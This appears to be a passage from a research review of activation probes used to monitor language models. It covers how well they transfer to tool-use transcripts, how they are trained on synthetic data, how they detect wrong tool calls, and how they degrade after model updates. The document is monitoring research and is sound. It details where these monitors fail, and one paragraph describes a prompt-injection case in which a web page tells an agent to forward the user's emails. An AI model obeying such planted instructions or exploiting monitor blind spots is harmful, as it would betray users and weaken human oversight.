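| User's message | What is Acme trading at? | A short question |
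| Call with arguments | get_price(ticker="ACME") | None |
| Returned data | {"price": 41.20, "delay_seconds": 0} | None |
| Model's reply | Acme is trading at $41.20. | None |

Here, the evidence of the stakes is in the system prompt and the function definitions. The user's message contains none of it, but is the only part of the transcript that resembles the probe's training data.

The activations for "ACME" in the call can reflect the system prompt, so a probe could distinguish this call from an identical one made by a homework helper. But none of the synthetic messages has a system prompt, so the probe can't learn to make this distinction in training.

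### How language models wrote ToolACE

In *ToolACE*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced data for training models to call functions. They had a language model read technical manuals and similar documents and list things that software might do, such as getting a weather forecast. Language models then wrote function definitions from these lists. With some real functions added, the pool contained 26,507 functions in 390 domains.

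Language models wrote each conversation by playing the user, the assistant and the tool. The functions never ran, and the model playing the tool made up plausible results.

Liu and colleagues also removed mistakes. They generated each of the assistant's actions several times and kept an action only if the decisions agreed. Automatic rules rejected calls with missing arguments or unknown function names, and language models rejected calls with argument values that nobody had supplied. Removing mistakes makes sense for training data, but real logs contain failed calls, error messages and agents that carry on after misreading a result.

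Because ToolACE is also synthetic, a good score on it would show transfer only between two synthetic distributions. A poor score would still be informative, because it would mean the probe has trouble even with clean transcripts.

### Results on ToolACE

Checkervarty's probes had an average AUROC of 0.798 on ToolACE with 80 synthetic examples, 0.818 with 170 and 0.820 with 590. At best, they ranked about 180 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20 to 36 on the other three high-stakes sets. With 734 transcripts, the margin of error is about ±0.03, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. More examples of the same type would probably not close it, since going from 170 to 590 made almost no difference.

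McKenzie and colleagues report that their probe missed a large share of the high-stakes transcripts in ToolACE, though it still did about as well as the prompted and fine-tuned classifiers. Unusually doubtful labels probably don't explain the misses, because the human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the ToolACE transcripts they checked, the same as their average across all six datasets.

Individual scores on this dataset are sensitive to training settings. McKenzie and colleagues raised the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B's score on the development transcripts from below 0.7 to about 0.9 by updating the model after every four batches of two messages instead of every 128. With about 8,000 messages, this meant roughly 1,000 updates per pass through the data instead of 31. The gain was larger than the difference in scores between Checkervarty's best and worst high-stakes datasets.

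The prompt used to generate the synthetic examples can matter almost as much. For Checkervarty, Claude Opus 5 read the ToolACE transcripts and wrote five different prompts. The fitted curves for the resulting probes levelled off at values between 0.74 and 0.91.

### Stakes that depend on the setting

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the missed transcripts to stakes that depend on where the agent is deployed. A routine share price, for example, becomes high-stakes at a financial company. They add that the system prompts don't describe some of this context.

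However, missing context cannot explain many of the probe's errors on ToolACE, because GPT-4o labelled the transcripts from their text alone and had no deployment information beyond what was in the probe's input.

Checkervarty's ceiling of 0.981, averaged over the four high-stakes sets, also suggests that the necessary information is present. Even if the other three scores were perfect, the ceiling on ToolACE would still be about 0.92, well above the 0.82 from training on his synthetic examples.

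GPT-4o may often have inferred the setting from indirect clues, such as a function called place_order, which suggests a trading service even if the system prompt never mentions one. Other models may draw different conclusions. Claude Opus 5 rejected about a fifth of the contested ToolACE labels when it reviewed them. A probe trained on other text may not learn GPT-4o's labelling conventions, as one trained on ToolACE can, so some of the apparent misses could be disagreements about what counts as high-stakes.

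The problem is harder for an operator when the transcripts omit what an agent's output does. If only the company's staff know that the output triggers automatic trades, neither the probe nor a language model labelling the transcripts will have that information. A test set labelled from transcripts alone would not reveal the resulting failures.

### Length and unfamiliar format

ToolACE transcripts average 804 tokens, about eight times as many as the synthetic messages. Length alone is a poor explanation for the probes' results on these transcripts, because the medical reports in MT Samples are almost as long and Checkervarty's probes reached 0.980 on them. A transcript can include long definitions of functions the model never calls, whereas much of a medical report may be relevant to the stakes. These definitions could dilute the evidence in a pooled score, or cause false alarms if an unused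 function sounds dangerous.

The unfamiliar format probably matters more. Unlike McKenzie and colleagues, Checkervarty included synthetic tool-calling conversations in the training data, and his results suggest they helped. Without them, the probe achieved only 68% of its usual improvement on ToolACE, the largest loss among the four high-stakes sets. AUROC on ToolACE was also 0.10 lower when he replaced the full description of the test data with a short prompt that didn't describe the transcripts' format.

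Even with tool-calling examples in the probe's training data, the AUROC was only 0.82, so exposure to the format is not enough for good transfer. Meta trained Llama 3 itself on synthetic conversations with function calls (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), so models in this family probably already have features for interpreting them.

Tool-calling examples teach a probe about both the format and the consequences of using tools, so these results cannot separate their effects. A better experiment would start with two groups of matched pairs. In one group, the function makes the stakes obvious, as when one agent issues a tornado warning and the other retrieves last year's energy consumption. In the other, both agents make the same call and only the stated setting differs, as when one works for a brokerage and the other is a homework helper.

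The researchers would write each pair as ordinary chat and as a tool-use transcript, with versions of about 100 and 800 tokens. They would use the same irrelevant text to lengthen both members of a pair, and have people label the results. A probe trained only on chat messages could then show these patterns:

| Pattern in the probe's AUROC | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Low whenever only the setting differs, but high when the function makes the stakes obvious | Dependence on the setting |
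| Lower at 800 tokens than at 100, in both formats | Length |
| Lower for transcripts than for chat of the same length, even when the stakes are obvious | Unfamiliar format |

More than one pattern could appear, and length might matter only in transcripts. Neither McKenzie and colleagues nor Checkervarty ran this comparison.

### Detecting wrong or invented calls

Other researchers have trained probes to detect wrong tool calls rather than high-stakes ones. A $50,000 bank transfer can be exactly what the user requested, and a weather forecast for the wrong city may do no harm. An operator might treat a call as most urgent when both kinds of probe flag it. McKenzie and colleagues similarly suggest combining their probe with probes for deception or task-specific errors.

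Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested 18 language models on 750 examples each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. An automatic checker marked each call as correct or assigned it to one of six error types, such as an invented function name or a missing argument. One type is hard for ordinary software to catch because the argument has the right form but the wrong value, as when a request about Paris, Texas becomes a call for Paris, France.

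The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation of the tool call's last token, using 70% of the examples, and tested it on the rest. They left out models that made errors on 20% or more of the examples. For most of the remaining models, AUROC was above 0.80 across most layers. It was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion, and highest in the middle to late layers.

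Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some error types and tested them on others. AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, which they interpret as evidence that the probes detect incorrectness in general. The probes may instead detect difficult requests, since a model is more likely to make every type of error on them. Comparing correct and incorrect calls for the same request would help rule this out.

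The results for individual models are imprecise, but the overall pattern across models is more reliable. A model that is right 90% of the time makes only about 75 errors in 750 examples, and about 22 of those errors are in the test set. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained small neural networks on the final layer's activations. For each call, they combined the activations of the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. These networks can score a call before the software runs it, so the system can still block it, ask the user or try again.

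The data came from Glaive, a public function-calling dataset, and covered calculations in areas such as finance, health and shopping. The researchers compared 2,411 calls per language model with reference answers and divided them into training, validation and test sets. For comparison, they also ran each request three times and checked whether the model produced the same call:

| Language model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from repeating the request |
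|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.935 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The probe takes much less compute than repeating the request, but its accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of the calls were correct. For Llama, repeating the request caught 73% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 93.5%. The 27% of wrong calls it missed must therefore make up nearly all of the 6.5% of calls it misjudged, so about 24% of all calls were wrong. The same calculation gives about 24% for GPT-OSS and 11% for Qwen.

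A monitor that approved every call would be correct on about 76% of calls for Llama and GPT-OSS and 89% for Qwen. If Healy and colleagues tested the probes on the same mix of calls, two of the three probes were less accurate than this monitor. Those probes could still be useful for ranking calls by risk, because accuracy depends on the threshold.

In both studies, language models made the calls themselves, so the errors are real, but the requests came from existing datasets rather than natural logs from working agents. The training and test examples came from the same source, except that Yeats and colleagues varied the error types. They acknowledge that production calls can involve longer contexts, several turns and ambiguous function definitions.

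Activations also contain information about the steps around a call. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues showing that a linear probe can predict, before the model starts to answer, whether a request needs a tool. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) extends the idea to dependencies between calls, such as when one call uses another's result.

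Data returned by a tool create a further risk because an attacker may have written them. A web page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, and the model might follow it. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) examines whether probes trained on ordinary errors still work when someone deliberately interferes. It cites a paper by Dong and colleagues on how activations reveal exposure to such instructions. It also cites a paper whose title begins "When AUC 0.998 is not enough", which proposes stricter tests for probes on agents that operate a computer.

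## Closing the gap with broader synthetic data and a few deployment examples

Most transfer errors seem to come from the training examples, since a probe trained on the test sources themselves reaches an AUROC of about 0.98 on high-stakes situations. A developer can improve the examples by having a language model write a broader or better-targeted set, or by adding a few labelled conversations from the setting where the probe will run. Checkervarty studied synthetic data most closely, in an October 2026 preprint, and McKenzie and colleagues tested adding deployment examples.

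### How many synthetic examples a probe needs

Checkervarty, an independent researcher, trained probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following, and tested them on 14 datasets totalling 6,462 conversations. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B each wrote 600 training examples per concept for each of two prompts. He trained the probes on random draws of 10 to 590 examples, usually with eight draws at each size. The main results use Gemma-3-27B.

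A learning curve shows how AUROC changes with the number of training examples. To compare curves that start and end at different heights, he fitted this formula to each one:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the level it rises from, U is the level it approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the AUROC is halfway between L and U, because the denominator is 2 when n equals m.

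The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Suppose the curves for two probes both rise from 0.50 towards 0.95 with k = 1, but the first has a half-gain size of 22 and the second 164. With 80 examples, the first probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 and the second 0.65. With 590 examples, they reach 0.93 and 0.85. When k is 1, reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 examples for the first probe and 1,500 for the second.

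The measured scores show the same difference without relying on the fitted formula. These figures are for prompts that described the test data, and the ranges cover the four writing models:

| Concept | AUROC lost by using 80 examples instead of 590 | Examples after which doubling the set adds at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.01–0.02 | 110–170 |
| Harmful replies | 0.01–0.06 | 110–350 |
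| Instruction-following | 0.08–0.21 | 350 to more than 590 |

A small half-gain size means that more examples of the same type will soon stop helping, whether or not the probe is good. The level U measures how good the probe can become. On ToolACE, for example, the high-stakes probes stopped improving early, at an AUROC of about 0.82.

Checkervarty concludes that the concept determines how much data a probe needs. The concept and the test set together account for 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, while the writing model, the probed model and the prompt account for less than 10%. About half of the variance is unexplained, partly because the fits are noisy. For instruction-following, the choice of writing model matters about as much as the choice of test set.

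Instruction-following also needed the most data on two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B. On Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-following probes barely learned anything. Many of the smaller models' learning curves were still rising at 590 examples, so their probes may need more data than Gemma's did.

### How far one kind of conversation teaches the others

The number of test sets could explain only part of why instruction-following needs more examples. It has six test sets, while the other two concepts have four each. If every test set needed its own examples, instruction-following would need 1.5 times as much data, but its median half-gain size is more than seven times as large.

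To find the cause, Checkervarty treated each test set as one kind of conversation. The high-stakes kinds are chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-use transcripts. The instruction-following kinds each involve a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a document the user supplied.

For each kind, he trained probes on three versions of the synthetic data: examples of that kind alone, the whole mixed set, and the mixed set without that kind. He tested all three on the matching test set. Separately, he trained a probe on one kind of synthetic example and tested it on the other synthetic kinds. He calls the resulting AUROC the transfer AUROC, T. The medians were:

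| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds, K | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size using only the matching kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size using the whole mixed set | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the mixed set's improvement that remains without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Transfer AUROC, T | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The half-gain sizes for the mixed sets are lower than the medians of 22 and 164, partly because this test used only the prompts that described the test data and included training sets as small as two examples.

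A probe trained on only one kind of example needs about the same number of examples for all three concepts. The concepts differ in how much the other kinds help. For high-stakes situations, eight mixed examples help about as much as seven of the matching kind, because a clinical document also helps the probe recognise a serious consultation. An example of an unjustified refusal is much less helpful for recognising a reply that contradicts a document.

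The mixed half-gain size for instruction-following is about ten times that of the other two concepts. A 1.6-fold difference in the need for each kind accounts for part of this, and coverage accounts for the remaining sixfold difference. Checkervarty reports that coverage explains 79% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Examples of other kinds can even hinder the probe. In one instruction-following test, the user changes the subject and the incorrect reply repeats the answer to the earlier question. The half-gain size was about 20 with matching examples and about 600 with the mixed set, although the second figure is beyond the largest set he tested. If the other five kinds had no effect, about 120 mixed examples would be enough, because they would include about 20 matching ones. The much larger figure suggests that the other kinds pulled the probe towards features that did not work on this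 test.

The three concepts ranked in the same order when he used labelled examples from the test sources (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59), so the difference between them does not come only from how language models write examples. With these labelled examples, coverage explained 66% of the gap.

The synthetic transfer scores probably overstate how well the probes work on natural text. When probes trained on one synthetic kind were run on the actual test sets for the other kinds, the median scores fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction-following.

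### Estimating the number of examples in advance

Checkervarty turns the transfer AUROC into a rule for planning a synthetic set:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by the half-gain size for one kind alone. The rule is a straight line between two extremes. If T is 1, training on one kind transfers perfectly to the others, so R is 1. If T is 0.5, which is chance, only one example in K is useful for any given test, so R is K.

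The calculation for each concept is:

- **High-stakes situations:** 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.1. The measured median was 1.2.
- **Harmful replies:** 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 = 1.8. The measured median was 2.1.
- **Instruction-following:** 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. The measured median was 5.3.

The rule works well for the first two concepts but underestimates how many examples are needed for the third, instruction following, where it matters most. The half-gain size for one kind of instruction-following example was 11, so a developer using the rule would expect about 33 mixed examples to give half of the improvement. The measured median for the mixed sets was 117.

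On synthetic data, the rule comes within a factor of two of the measured value on eight of 13 test sets. It does so on 12 of 14 when T and R both come from examples drawn from the test sources, but a developer without deployment data could not calculate T this way. Guessing √K without measuring T comes within a factor of two on seven of the 13 and at least ten of the 14. Measuring T therefore adds fairly little for an individual test set, but it is more useful for ranking concepts, since √K is the same for high-stakes situations and harmful replies.

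Checkervarty also tried to predict the half-gain size from the test data's activations. None of the 118 properties he tested predicted it better than the concept's average, which a developer can know only after running the experiment.

The half-gain sizes are uncertain. On about a third of the curves with a measurable improvement, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. He also left out 68 curves that hardly rose. In 49 of these, the instruction-following examples never produced a probe better than chance. The median of 164 therefore describes only the sets from which a probe learned something, and makes instruction-following look easier than it was.

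With only three concepts, the comparison also depends on how he chose the kinds. The instruction-following sets each isolate a different failure, while the high-stakes sets differ mainly in subject and format. If a developer wanted to detect only unjustified refusals, and the test sets covered refusals in medicine, law and customer service, a probe trained on one kind might transfer very well to the others. He points out that the kinds in all three suites differ about equally in situation and conversation shape. But transfer depends on whether the same features separate positive from negative examples in each kind, and the choice of test sets can change that.

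His results still refine the usual advice to make training data as varied as possible. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe needed training data from diverse distributions to generalise broadly. A study of truthfulness probes by Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), which Checkervarty cites, found that adding datasets kept helping, while ten examples from each dataset worked as well as 800. Variety should help most when training on one kind of input does little to improve a probe's performance on the others. If it helps a lot, a developer can leave one kind out with less loss in performance, though even the high-stakes probes did noticeably worse on tool-use transcripts without matching examples.

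### Describing the expected traffic

Checkervarty used two prompts to simulate developers with different amounts of information. The general prompt gave the writing model a definition of the concept and an example, and asked for short, varied conversations. The detailed prompt added a paragraph describing each kind of conversation in the test sets and requested one kind at a time. It also allowed longer conversations and system prompts.

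With 590 examples, the average AUROCs were as follows, again with ranges over the four writing models:

| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | At least 0.98 |
| Instruction-following | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

On average across the writing models, the description closed about half the gap to the ceiling for high-stakes situations and instruction-following, but made almost no difference for harmful replies. The detailed prompt changes the subjects, format and length of the examples together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

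The higher scores show how well synthetic examples can stand in for traffic that a developer already understands. They are not evidence of transfer to an unseen distribution, because he wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets were built and included individual scenarios, such as an agent issuing a tornado warning. A hospital planning to monitor discharge letters could describe them accurately and might get a similar benefit, but a company launching a general chatbot might not know what to describe.

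The general prompt is a better test of unseen distributions, but training those probes still used labelled development examples from the same sources as the test sets. Checkervarty repeatedly checked each probe on these examples (1,908 for high-stakes situations) and stopped training when the score no longer improved. This prevents a probe from fitting the synthetic data too closely, but a developer with no deployment data could not do it. How much it raised the scores is unknown.

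McKenzie and colleagues ran a stricter test in this respect, because their synthetic messages were not based on descriptions of the test sets and they tested on two datasets that played no part in development. Their probe on Gemma-3-27B averaged an AUROC of 0.913 over six datasets, compared with about 0.88 over four for the general prompts. This may be because their 8,000 messages covered many more topics, tones and forms. However, the probes, the models that wrote the messages and the test sets also differ, so this is only weak evidence that broader training data can replace a description of the test set.

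More specific prompts did not always help. For each test set, Checkervarty also wrote a short prompt with one sentence describing the situation and one for each label. The resulting probes came within 0.03 of the detailed prompt's AUROC on eight of the 14 sets. On four others, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.23 lower because the short prompt left out a form that the labels depended on. A developer who knows the subject of the traffic may therefore still leave an important detail out of the prompt.

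He also tried searching for the probe's mistakes automatically. A language model wrote conversations intended to fool the probe, a second model judged them, and the successful ones went into the next training set together with minimally edited versions that had the opposite label. Without a description of the traffic, ten rounds raised AUROC by only 0.01 for high-stakes situations and 0.04 for instruction-following. With the description, the gains were 0.05 and 0.12. No version did better than the best ordinary synthetic set for its concept, so this more complicated search did not remove the need to know what the traffic would look like.

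### Adding labelled examples from deployment

If a developer can label even a few conversations from deployment, the probe doesn't have to rely entirely on someone's description of them. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on their synthetic messages and trained them for 20 more passes on examples from the development splits, half of them high-stakes. For comparison, they trained other probes on these examples alone. They repeated each run five times and averaged AUROC over the four datasets with development splits.

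Adding just 32 deployment examples improved the probes. With enough examples, both the attention and softmax probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best prompted classifier in the study. Training on the synthetic messages first helped a lot when there were few deployment examples. This benefit shrank as the number grew, but it remained at 256 examples.

Checkervarty's experiments give a rough idea of what deployment examples can do on their own. The following table compares training on synthetic examples from the detailed prompt, averaged over the writing models, with training on labelled examples from the test sources:

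| Examples | High-stakes: synthetic / test sources | Harmful replies: synthetic / test sources | Instruction-following: synthetic / test sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| 170 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.93 |

With 30 examples, training on data from the test sources has no clear advantage over training on synthetic data. As the number of examples grows, an advantage appears sooner for harmful replies and instruction-following than for high-stakes situations, where good synthetic examples remain competitive up to about 170. Part of the advantage may come from shortcuts in the test sources, such as templated refusals, which a probe can learn only from examples that contain them.

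The improvement in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues may also partly reflect how GPT-4o labels each type of text, since GPT-4o labelled both the deployment and test examples. In a real system, a developer would want the labels to follow the operator's definition of high-stakes, and this labelling may take expert time. A few dozen examples are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, even if they are enough to improve the ranking.

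The experiment left out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, which have no development split. Mental Health would have been the most useful test of whether a few deployment examples can fix a probe that transfers poorly, because the original probe did badly on it.

Finding the examples could take longer than labelling them. A balanced set of 32 needs 16 high-stakes conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, someone would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find them. Reviewing only the conversations that the existing probe flags would be much faster. At a 1% false positive rate, about 4% of the best probe's flags would be correct, so a reviewer would find 16 high-stakes conversations among roughly 400 flagged ones. But the probe already catches all of these. To correct its misses, the developer would also need another source, such as user reports or a sample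 labelled by a larger model.

### Fine-tuning the probe or mixing the data

In their main experiment, McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on synthetic messages and then fine-tuned it on deployment examples. They also tried mixing the two sets from the start, including each deployment example five times so that the synthetic messages would not dominate. Mixing worked slightly worse.

The small share of deployment examples in the mixed training set may explain the difference. With 32 deployment examples, the five copies of each make up 160 of about 8,160 training examples, or 2%. With 256, they make up 14%. The mixed probe therefore fits mainly GPT-4o's messages, while fine-tuning ends with training on deployment text alone. McKenzie and colleagues report results only for five copies, so giving the deployment examples more weight might remove the difference.

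Fine-tuning on so few examples could also make a probe forget what it learned from the synthetic set. Their settings limited this risk because all 32 examples fit into one batch of up to 128, so 20 passes made only 20 updates. So few updates leave the probe fairly close to its starting point, which may be why synthetic training continued to help. They tested the resulting probes only on datasets with development splits, so the results do not show whether adapting a probe to one setting made it worse in others.

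The comparison with prompted classifiers is uneven because only the probes learned from labelled deployment examples. The researchers used development data to choose the wording of the prompts but did not put labelled examples in them. They also did not give the deployment examples to the fine-tuned classifiers. With those examples, the fine-tuned classifiers might have improved as much as the probes, or more.

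It is hard to guess whether the probe or the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would benefit more from deployment examples. Without them, the fine-tuned model had a higher AUROC than the probe but needed more synthetic data to reach its best performance. The probe might therefore gain more from 32 deployment examples, and the fine-tuned model more from several hundred. McKenzie and colleagues did not compare the two after adapting both, which they list as a limitation. Their experiment supports adapting a probe with deployment examples, but not the claim that an adapted probe is better than an adapted language model.

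### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A developer can also keep the probe unchanged and have a language model check the texts whose probe scores are least certain. McKenzie and colleagues send a chosen share of texts, those with scores nearest the median, to a second classifier and average the two scores. Sending 40% of texts to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same average AUROC as running that classifier on everything. Overall, they report equivalent performance for two to three times less computation. The second classifier has to be reasonably good, since adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B gave much worse results than using the probe alone. No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B at its best.

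Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of the median. The probe's classification stands if its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the cases in between. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. They also report a lower error at about one-fiftieth of Gemini's cost. That saving would require passing on only about 2% of the text, so it probably comes from different thresholds than the 8% figure. Neither arrangement catches a dangerous text that the probe confidently scores low, because the larger model never receives it.

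### When the monitored model changes

A probe that works well in deployment can fail after the developer updates the language model, because the update changes the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept them fixed while changing the models. The paper compares quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Across probes, layers and updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the quantization tests, 43% of the LoRA tests, and 54% of the tests that applied LoRA to a quantized model.

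Across all updates, the high-stakes probe lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but the share of positives it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. An operator who checked only AUROC could miss a serious loss. This probe's training and test examples came from the same synthetic dataset, so the experiment does not test what happens when the model and the type of text change together.

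The updated activations usually still contained the information, since new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. The original probe then scores the mapped activations. In a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to regain half of the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count. The developer has to keep the old model, or its activations on suitable prompts, and should still test the repaired probe on labelled examples.

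Bakker and Louizos tested whether their method of describing activations by their angles to anchor prompts helps probes keep working after a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and tested safety probes on XSTest, a collection of dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100. Anchored probes that combined several layers lost 3 to 4 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 1 point or less on the 7-billion-parameter model.

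Combining layers seems to matter as much as the anchors, since anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost 7 to 13 points on the larger model. The losses also depend on the details of the update, so a developer cannot assume that a probe that still works after one round of fine-tuning will work after the next. Duan's XSTest probe was the most stable of his four, with a median loss of half a point across all updates.
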